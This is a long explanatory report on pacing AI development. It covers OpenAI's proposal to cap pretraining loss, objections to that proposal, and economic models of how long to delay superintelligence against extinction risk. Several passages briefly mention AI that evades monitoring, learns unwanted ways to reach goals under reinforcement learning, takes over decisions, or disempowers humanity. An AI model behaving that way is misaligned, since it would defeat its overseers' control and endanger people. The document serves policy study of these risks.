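On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argued that most AI techniques draw on intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he therefore proposed perplexity as a measure that companies could compare and use in shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

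*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots the loss against each model's release date and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months if the faster rate continued, compared with nearly three years at the old rate.

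The factor of seven is less reliable than it looks because the slower line averages over two quite different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, then hardly changed until the end of 2025. The 2026 acceleration is very large compared with those flat years, but not compared with the jump to GPT-4. The fit also uses few models, all from one company.

The test text also has problems. OpenAI used code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the company admits the sample is small. It also reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for GPT-4o's change in how text is split into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and has pointed out that recent models train more on code, which would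 help them predict this text in particular.

Other measures have also sped up, but by less and at different times:

| Measure | Speed after the change, compared with before | When it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score | 1.9 times | April 2024 |
| METR's time horizon | 1.4 times | October 2024 |
| Anthropic's own version of ECI | 1.9 times | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 7.1 times | February 2026 |

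The figures for 2024 come from Epoch AI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR estimated the change in Anthropic's index and thought AI had probably caused much of it, though METR had no decisive evidence.

Epoch's public index doesn't show a break in 2026 like the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation that METR researchers published on 5 December. Models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens as they work on a problem, so a model could predict text much better without a matching rise in its benchmark scores. The researchers call this a hypothesis, and it has had less review than METR's usual reports.

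### A limit based on perplexity

Eight days after Pachocki's post, Altman and Brockman published a proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. They do not think alignment alone would be enough. Humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

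Pachocki's yardstick would give their proposal numerical limits, based on loss and other measurements. Companies would all adopt the same limits and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. For example, a company could agree not to train a model to a loss below 0.70 until its monitoring had passed a particular test.

Perplexity is an awkward measure for this purpose, though, because the proposal concerns ability relative to people. Even early language models predicted the next token better than people can, so human performance can't serve as the scale's starting point. Using perplexity would require knowing which loss corresponds to which degree of superiority over people, and nobody can work that out yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

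Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time, and praised loss as a research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how steeply the curves fall but not the loss values.

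Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures, which use Anthropic's version of ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic's index relies mostly on internal tests, according to the notes in *Epoch AI*, so outsiders cannot reproduce it. But o3 is also well above GPT-4.5 in Epoch's public scores, at 147 to 138.

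Kaplan also argues that developers could shift the number by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives an extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z and so has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, however capable it is. Inspectors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

The last objection, from Kaplan, is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. This concern is reasonable, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching a goal, and the model may learn to reach it in ways nobody wanted. A limit that covered only pretraining could therefore slow AI development while making AI less safe.

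Ivanov estimated how much a limit on loss would slow progress. Using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best downloadable models overall. So about half of the progress (52 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 to 75) would have continued even if loss had stopped falling.

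On this estimate, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace. The real effect would probably be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would work harder on everything else. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models. Still, his results were similar whether he measured loss on code or on other text, which makes Ord's worry about code less serious.

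### Measuring early or measuring late

Before training a model, a company knows how much compute it will use. It learns the model's loss during pretraining, before reinforcement learning has made the model much more useful. A limit on either can stop a dangerous model before it exists. But as methods improve, the same limit on compute or loss allows more capable models. If Ivanov's estimate holds, a loss limit that stayed the same for two years would let models gain about 14 ECI points, a year of progress at the current rate.

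Tests of capability measure the danger more directly but give results later. By the time a company learns that a model can evade monitoring or do most AI research, the model already exists, somebody could steal it, and staff may have started using it. Kaplan wants to track several such measures together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

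The sensible choice is to use both kinds of measure for different jobs. Evaluators can use compute and loss to determine when to stop and test a model, and whether the company may continue can depend on the test results. Every six months or so, the parties would compare new models' loss with their test results and tighten the limits by as much as methods had improved.

They would also have to decide in advance what to do when the measures disagree, as happened in 2026. Using the measure that shows the fastest progress could delay AI for months because of a statistical artefact, while using the one that shows the slowest could mean missing the start of recursive self-improvement. If catastrophe is a serious possibility, the second mistake is worse, so they should use the measure that shows the fastest progress until somebody can explain the disagreement.

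## Counting the lives a delay saves and costs

Whether delaying superintelligence saves more lives than it loses depends mostly on whose lives count. The impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live, can justify waiting for decades. On the same facts, the person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist, usually favours a much shorter wait. Bostrom argued from the impersonal view in 2003 and from the person-affecting view in 2026.

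### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster contains about 10^13 stars, and if each could support 10 billion people, it would hold 10^23 people at a time. Humanity would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delayed settling the supercluster.

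Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, should put safety far ahead of advancing technology as fast as possible, because extinction would lose all future lives and a delay would lose only a tiny share of them. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he wrote that cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. If people could live among the stars for one billion years, a 10-million-year delay would lose 1 percent of that time, which is as bad in expectation as a one-percentage-point rise in extinction risk. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion.

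(The reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now typically use the phrase for what extinction would lose. Bostrom's title referred to the cost of delay.)

The argument assumes that the value of lives adds up however many there are, and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived. If the future were instead discounted at a steady 1 percent a year, a one-year delay would lose about 1 percent of the future's value rather than a billionth, and would have to lower the risk by about one percentage point to be worthwhile.

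### Safety progress against background risk

A civilisation that waits 10 million years to launch superintelligence may not survive the wait. Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom cites as a minimal treatment of the timing problem, accounts for this risk. It assumes that a successful superintelligence would protect humanity from all other threats, so the best time to launch is the one that gives humanity the highest chance of surviving both the wait and the launch.

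Let r be the yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI, and p the probability that launching superintelligence causes extinction. Safety research lowers p at a rate s, so after t years p has fallen from its starting value p₀ to p₀e^(−st). The chance of surviving everything is

e^(−rt) × (1 − p).

Waiting slightly longer raises the chance of a safe launch at a rate of sp a year. It also adds background risk, which lowers the overall chance at a rate of r(1 − p). Waiting is worthwhile until the two are equal, so the best time to launch is when sp = r(1 − p), or

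p = r/(r + s).

Suppose AI risk starts at 50 percent and falls at a rate of 10 percent a year (s = 0.10), while the background risk is 0.1 percent a year. The right time to launch is when AI risk has fallen to 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent. That takes (1/s) × ln(0.50/0.0099), or about 39 years.

The background risk, r, is a guess, but the best wait isn't very sensitive to it. If r were 1 percent a year, ten times as high, it would be best to launch after 17 years, when the risk from AI would be 9 percent. If r included only natural threats, at 1 in 10,000 per century, the best wait would be about 108 years. A government worried mainly about its own survival might use a high r, because it could lose a war that humanity would survive. It would then accept more AI risk than is best for humanity.

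The formula is also a problem for anyone who wants a permanent halt. If safety research achieves nothing, s is zero and the formula gives p = 1, so launching immediately is best however dangerous AI is. This is because humanity cannot survive a constant background risk forever, so even a small chance of a safe launch is better than none.

### Forty years or 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom asks what would be best for people alive today. He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he supposes, medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Someone who stayed at that rate, about 0.07 percent a year, would live another 1,400 years on average.

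If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

The general version allows for the quality of life too. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the value of a year of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if

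x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

If life after the launch were both longer and twice as good, the limit would rise from 97.1 to 98.6 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, giving people 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33 percent if the quality of life stayed the same and 67 percent if it doubled.

Bostrom told a critic that this model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that it would be misleading to call a 97 percent risk "acceptable" on that basis. The model's choice is also artificial, because people could launch later, when the risk is lower.

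### How long existing people should wait

The next model lets safety research lower the risk at a rate s, as in Binder's. Suppose people wait slightly longer, for a short time dt. They gain dt years of ordinary life. The risk falls by sp dt, and a successful launch is worth 1/m₁ years to each of them. But a share m₀dt of them die before the launch and lose the (1 − p)/m₁ years it would have given them on average. The best time to launch is when the gains equal the loss:

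1 + sp/m₁ = m₀(1 − p)/m₁.

Multiplying by m₁ and solving for p gives

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s).

With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1400 and s = 0.10, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to 0.0243/0.125, or about 19 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, reaching that level takes (1/0.10) × ln(0.50/0.194), or about 9.5 years. On the impersonal view, the same starting risk and safety progress gave a wait of 39 years.

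Waiting longer is not always better when safety research is slow. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the two views give these results:

| Rate at which AI risk falls (s) | Existing people: risk at launch | Existing people: wait | All future people: risk at launch | All future people: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 a year | 50% | None | 9% | 170 years |
| 0.10 a year | 19% | 9.5 years | 1% | 39 years |
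| 1 a year | 2.4% | 3 years | 0.1% | 6 years |

If the risk falls by only about 1 percent a year (s = 0.01), existing people should launch at once as long as it is below 69 percent, because most of them would die before safety improved much. If it falls by 63 percent a year (s = 1), a short wait is enough. The longest waits come at rates in between, but with a 50 percent starting risk, no rate justifies existing people waiting more than about 9.6 years. On the impersonal view, slower safety progress means a longer wait, because later generations also benefit from the lower risk.

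Bostrom gives the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress, including these:

| Yearly cut in AI risk | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

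(The 9.4 years differs slightly from the 9.5 above because a 10 percent cut each year is a little faster than a continuous rate of 0.10.)

Neither view's best date is terrible for the other. In the worked example, the outcomes depend on the launch date as follows:

| Launch after | Average remaining life of people alive today | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 700 years | 50% |
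| 9.5 years | 899 years | 80% |
| 20 years | 807 years | 91% |
| 39 years | 548 years | 95% |

Waiting 20 years instead of 9.5 would reduce existing people's life expectancy by about a tenth and raise humanity's chance of survival by 11 percentage points. Waiting another 19 years would reduce their life expectancy far more and add only 4 points to the chance of survival. Someone who gives some weight to both views could reasonably choose to wait about 20 years.

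The 9.5-year wait is probably too short even for existing people, because the model has them dying too soon. A death rate of 1/40 gives the right average remaining life, but it also has 2.5 percent of people dying each year. The actual figure is about 0.8 percent, or 62 million people a year, based on Bostrom's count of 170,000 deaths a day. Most people alive today will die several decades from now, so far fewer of them would die during a ten-year delay than the model implies. Using 1 percent for m₀, to allow for today's population growing older, lengthens the wait to about 18 years.

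Individuals would also choose different dates. By the same formula, someone with ten years left to live would want to launch within a month, while someone with 60 years left would wait about 13 years. Bostrom says people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose or less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the delay.

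### Discounting, better lives and caution

So far, a year of life centuries from now has counted as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, even their own. Bostrom models this with a discount rate of 3 percent a year, which makes an expected 1,400 years worth about 33 years today, and 40 years worth about 18. If the only choice were between now and never, the highest risk worth taking would then fall from 97 percent to 44 percent, so the 97 percent figure depends heavily on valuing years that are centuries away.

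Bostrom then assumes that life becomes twice as good after a successful launch, which favours launching sooner. Finally, he allows for people valuing each extra year less as their lives get longer. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Bostrom uses a standard formula in which the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 1 − γ, and takes γ = 0.26 from research in health economics. Applying this to plain life-years makes a life 35 times as long worth only about 14 times as much.

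Each row of this table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it:

| Assumptions | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | No wait | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | No wait | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| Each extra year worth less | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

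The results are fairly stable when the risk falls by 10 percent a year, but vary enormously when it falls by 1 percent. Nobody has measured how fast safety research lowers the risk, so the 10 percent column may give a false sense of precision.

A launch can still be very dangerous after a moderate wait. Under all the assumptions in the table, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, a launch after 8.4 years would have a 21 percent chance of killing everyone.

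### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's case for a late pause assumes that safety research will speed up once researchers have AGI to study, then slow down as they run out of easier problems. In one set of scenarios, the risk falls as follows:

- by 5 percent a year until AGI exists
- at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years afterwards
- by 25 percent over the following year
- by 5 percent a year for five more years
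- by 2 percent a year from then on.

The first 1.3 years with AGI cut the risk almost in half, which would take more than 12 years at the earlier rate. Bostrom calculates how long developers should pause between building AGI and deploying it fully:

| Time until AGI exists | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
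| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Many of these pauses end exactly when a period of faster progress ends, after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. Bostrom chose those periods for illustration, so the table is weak evidence that a pause should last 1.3 years. It does support the more general advice to pause while researchers are learning quickly and stop when they no longer are. (In a further version, developers test the system as they wait and adjust the pause to the results.)

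"Slow to berth" refers to the pause. "Swift to harbor" comes from letting developers also choose how quickly they reach AGI. If AGI is five years away and today's risk is 50 percent, the best plan would be to build it immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Waiting the five years would lower the risk by only 5 percent a year, too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime. At a starting risk of 80 percent, however, even slow progress in lowering the risk is worth the wait, and the best plan is to take the full five years and then pause for 2.2 years.

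The advice to hurry therefore depends on today's safety research being much less productive than research on AGI will be. If researchers could make equally fast progress before and after AGI, it wouldn't matter how developers divided the wait between the two periods. Amodei thinks research on current models has become highly productive, so he has reason to reject the advice.

### Would people really live for centuries?

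Superintelligence might be unable to stop ageing, or might take many decades to do so. This doubt changes the result very little for people who want to maximise their expected years of life. Suppose a successful launch has a one-in-ten chance of giving people 1,400 years to live and otherwise adds nothing. Their average remaining life after it would be 176 years. In the worked example, the best wait would rise only from 9.5 years to 11.7. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, the best wait would be about 23 years. The case for hurrying would then depend on a small chance of an enormous benefit, which many people distrust in arguments about the far future.

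The benefits may also go to only a few people. One commenter on Bostrom's paper suggested that only billionaires might get the longer lives. If 3,000 people gained 1,360 years each and nobody else gained anything, the average gain across the world's population would be under five hours. An average gain that small could not justify any substantial risk to everyone else.

Medicine could also improve without superintelligence, so that fewer people would die during a delay. In the scenario with AGI available today and a 50 percent risk, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate falls to 1/1400 before the launch. With a lower discount rate of 1.5 percent, it rises to 14.9 years. Bostrom also imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years might then lead to no more deaths than waiting ten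 years does now.

A commenter objected that the paper admits how much such a breakthrough would matter but never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason for any pause to come as late as possible. But the same possibility can support a slowdown. If an agreement delayed superintelligence while letting existing AI improve medicine, fewer people would die during the delay than in a model that assumes medicine doesn't improve until superintelligence is launched.

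Another commenter, quetzal_rainbow, proposed cryonics, freezing people at death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it works, people who die during a delay would still have a chance of a longer life. Bostrom thinks existing methods have a reasonable chance of preserving people well enough, but points out that hardly anyone uses them.

None of these models includes an outcome worse than death, either. The commenter cousin_it argued that AI could leave large numbers of people in permanent servitude, perhaps because its owners aligned it only with themselves. If 1,400 years of servitude were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, each percentage point of probability of servitude would cancel out a percentage point of probability of success. The risk worth taking would then be lower, and a delay that prevented such an outcome would be worth more than the life-year figures indicate.

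### Do people want only more years for themselves?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the calculation leaves out things ordinary people want, such as for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a longer wait and concern for ageing parents a shorter one, so the two might roughly cancel. He agreed that not wanting the world to end needs a separate analysis, which the paper doesn't attempt. Of the person-affecting view, he said, "I would not argue that this is the correct stance". He thinks it may be part of a better view, and that it is useful to study the parts separately.

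Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the discussion took place, thought the person-affecting view was too implausible to be worth studying in this way. He compared doing so to asking what someone should do if they want to live and don't mind killing others to achieve it. He argued that earlier generations who reasoned like this would have gambled humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality. Governments do plan for people who don't exist yet, such as when they store nuclear waste for centuries. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on the current population and often leave debts to later generations. He said the person-affecting view approximates what governments do better than a view that counts all possible people equally.

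Both descriptions of governments can be true, because a government can care less about future people and still care about them. Even a little concern changes the answer considerably. One commenter recalculated Bostrom's results for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live 1,008 years. Every case in the table above that called for an immediate launch became a wait of at least four years. Bostrom's short delays therefore depend on people caring almost exclusively about those already alive, which is a much stronger assumption than that they care more about the living than about future people.

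The same commenter noticed that the go/no-go model treats two different gambles as equal. In the first, there is a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. In the second, 97 percent of people are certain to die and the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second gamble monstrous, yet it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even when the numbers match, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. His reply gives a good reason to reject the second gamble, but it doesn't make the first any more attractive.

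Another objection, from the mathematician Olle Häggström in *Full speed ahead!*, is that nobody asked the people whose lives are at stake. He expects that the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anybody launches superintelligence, though he doesn't require unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. He also accuses Bostrom of protecting himself with caveats while publishing work that could encourage companies to rush.

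Bostrom's reply to Kulveit partly answers this. A patient decides whether to have surgery, but can still benefit from knowing the odds. Calculating what would lengthen people's lives doesn't give anybody permission to act on the result. Requiring consent doesn't settle the timing, because people who die during a delay may not have agreed to wait. But it does put the burden of justification on whoever wants to take an irreversible risk with other people's lives, which seems right when most of those people would refuse the risk.

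### Would a future run by AI be worth less?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, questions the impersonal case for delay on its own terms. Proponents usually argue that extinction would destroy nearly all future value, so even a small reduction in AI risk is worth a long wait. Barnett replies that an asteroid that ended all complex life would destroy that value, but AIs that replaced humanity might not, because they could go on to build a civilisation of their own. If they had experiences or preferences that mattered morally, a utilitarian would have to count their well-being as much as ours.

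On this argument, an AI takeover would be terrible for the people it killed, but it might not cause an astronomical loss of value. The usual case for delay would then depend on a preference for the human species, which is not a utilitarian reason. Delay would also make people alive today wait longer for better medicine. Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could still defend delay by arguing that AIs would lack consciousness, have worse values or cause great suffering, but he complains that people who favour delay rarely make that argument in detail.

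One answer is that human descendants would probably share more of our values than AIs would, since the descendants would inherit our culture and biology. Barnett responds that AIs will also learn from human culture, through their training data. A second answer is that it is reasonable to care about humanity in particular rather than be strictly impartial. Anyone who gives this answer concedes Barnett's narrower point about utilitarianism, but most people are not strict utilitarians and don't need to defend delay on strictly utilitarian grounds.

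A utilitarian can also answer with Binder's formula. If a future run by AI is worth a fraction v of a human one, a takeover loses only 1 − v of the future's value, so the utilitarian multiplies the AI risk in the formula by 1 − v. The earlier example gave a wait of 39 years. That falls to 32 years if an AI future is worth half as much as a human one, and to 16 if it is worth 90 percent as much. The wait disappears only if v is above about 98 percent.

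Barnett's argument therefore works only if the AIs' future would be worth almost as much as ours on average, after allowing for the chance that it is worth nothing. The mere possibility that AIs would live worthwhile lives is not enough. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that AIs would have no experiences would have to believe that, if they did have them, their future would be about twice as valuable as humanity's.

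## Trading economic growth against the risk of extinction

Advanced AI could make people much richer as well as longer-lived, but the life-year models account only roughly for wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. He imagines a social planner who decides on everyone's behalf and tries to maximise expected well-being.

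### When more consumption stops being worth the danger

The planner can switch on an AI that makes consumption per person grow at rate g. Each year the AI runs, it has a probability d of killing everyone. Once the planner switches it off, the danger ends and consumption stays at the level it has reached.

Suppose a year of life is worth v times a year's consumption. Another year of AI adds a fraction g to consumption in every later year, and puts all those later years at risk with probability d. It is worthwhile as long as d × v is less than g, so the planner should stop when

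v = g/d.

To estimate v, Jones starts with the value US policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year. Average consumption was about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If g is 10 percent and d is 1 percent (Jones says he made up the figures for d), the planner should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

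The value of life, v, rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them. How quickly it rises depends on utility, u, the well-being people get from consumption. If utility is logarithmic, u and v both equal 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. v reaches 10 when consumption has grown about 55-fold (ln c = 4). That takes 40 years at 10 percent growth, and the cumulative risk of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent.

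Relative risk aversion measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and it equals 1 for logarithmic utility. When it equals 2, utility is u = 7 − 1/c, and v is 7c − 1. Then v reaches 10 when c is 11/7, so consumption rises by only 57 percent. The planner stops after 4.5 years, at a cumulative risk of 4.4 percent.

| Relative risk aversion | Consumption multiplies by | Years the AI runs | Risk of extinction |
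|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 8.1 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2.4% |

The row for 1.5 shows the result of Jones's formula for a value that Trammell and Aschenbrenner take as a central estimate from macroeconomics. This result is much closer to those in the cautious rows than to the one in the logarithmic row.

Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, since each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. With a risk aversion of 2, however, utility is 6 today and could never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better. That gain is usually too small to justify risking everyone's life.

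Even the planner with logarithmic utility would lose little by stopping early. Running the AI for 40 years gives an expected utility of 0.67 × 10, or 6.70, compared with 6 for never using it. Stopping after 20 years gives 0.82 × 8, or 6.55, which is about 2 percent less than running it for 40 years, and lowers the risk of extinction from 33 to 18 percent.

The answer is much more sensitive to d. If the AI is twice as dangerous, g/d is 5, which is below v's current value of 6, so in every row of the table the planner should never switch it on. But if average consumption were $56,000, the figure Jones uses in a later paper, v would start at about 4.5, and the planner with logarithmic utility would run the more dangerous AI for about five years. Because updating the consumption figure can change the answer from "never" to "about five years", the model cannot settle whether to build AI.

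### When AI also saves lives

In Jones's second model, the planner chooses once between adopting AI and never having it. All the danger comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half as many deaths |
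|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. In the model, the planner discounts the future by 2 percent a year, half of it for mortality. Halving mortality lowers the rate to 1.5 percent. This makes the future worth about a third more, enough to justify an extinction risk of up to a quarter.

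With a risk aversion of 2, halving mortality would justify an extinction risk of about 26 percent even if AI added nothing to growth. Including faster growth raises this only to 29 percent. For people with ordinary risk aversion, the economic case for dangerous AI therefore rests mostly on lower mortality, so the doubts about whether superintelligence would lengthen lives apply here too.

Caring more about the future can make the planner either more cautious or much less so. Jones lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points and assumes infinite consumption. If AI doesn't reduce mortality, the highest acceptable extinction risk at a risk aversion of 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would be a greater loss. If AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would also live longer. The 91 percent figure assumes that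 the only choice is between AI now and no AI ever. If people could wait for a safer AI, later generations could have the longer lives without anyone accepting that risk.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes AI development as given and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those it infected. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person, about $85,000.

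In Jones's main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones calculates that the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 percent of GDP, but it is zero in a third of them.

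These figures appear to be too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending a full year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and reduce the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. Jones values a life at $7.5 million by the time the danger arrives, so that reduction is worth about $19,000 per person. The model seems to include the safety gained from ten years of spending but only one year of the cost. If all ten years of cost are included, the main example justifies no spending, and spending 15.8 percent of GDP would be right if the AI risk were 10 percent instead of 1 percent.

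Some spending can still be justified after that correction, because the first few billion dollars of safety research would probably achieve far more per dollar than the last few trillion. Spending 0.1 percent of one year's GDP would cost $85 per person and would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than about 1 in 90,000.

Governments may not spend even that much. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) compares AI with asteroids, which could also kill people everywhere. The United States has spent at most about $3 billion on deflecting them. Given how much that probably lowered the danger, the spending implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of Jones's figure. Public opposition doesn't explain the low spending, since only 9 percent of Americans in a 2023 survey opposed asteroid defence by NASA. One reason may be that a country pays the whole cost of protecting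 the world but receives only part of the benefit. Chevalier expects this problem to be worse for AI, because a country that restrains its own developers also gives up income that others could take.

### Danger that arrives later

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study transformative AI, which they define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They split the probability of doom, meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment, into four parts:

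- p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives in the period.
- p₂ is the probability that it then takes over the most important decisions.
- p₃ is the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- p₄ is the probability that its goals are good at first but people cannot correct them when something goes wrong later.

The probability of doom is p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. If each probability is 50 percent, the first term is 12.5 percent and the second is 6.25 percent, for a total of about 19 percent. Jones's second model has no equivalent of the second term, because in that model the danger ends once people survive the launch.

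Growiec and Prettner find that a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction. If nobody could reduce the risk to zero, the planner might prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. This result fails only if utility has no upper limit, as in Jones's models. Growiec and Prettner's welfare formula counts consumption and humanity's survival but omits longer individual lives, the benefit that made Jones's planner willing to take large risks.

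Growiec and Prettner also assume that explosive growth requires an AI takeover, because a company or government that kept people in charge of decisions would be too slow. The outcome with the most wealth would therefore also be the most dangerous. Their model includes a third outcome, between stagnation and takeover, in which transformative AI arrives and people stay in charge. The economy would then grow faster than it does now, with no extinction risk from AI. Growiec and Prettner doubt that this would last, because firms that handed decisions to AI would outcompete those that didn't. But an agreement that bound all firms could remove that pressure, so their argument supports setting a collective pace as much as it supports giving up transformative AI.

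### When faster growth is safer

In Jones's first model, switching off the AI ends the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead assume that existing technology already carries state risk, which accumulates for as long as people remain at a given level of technology. Faster growth can then be safer overall, because people spend less time at each dangerous level, even if they reach the worst levels sooner.

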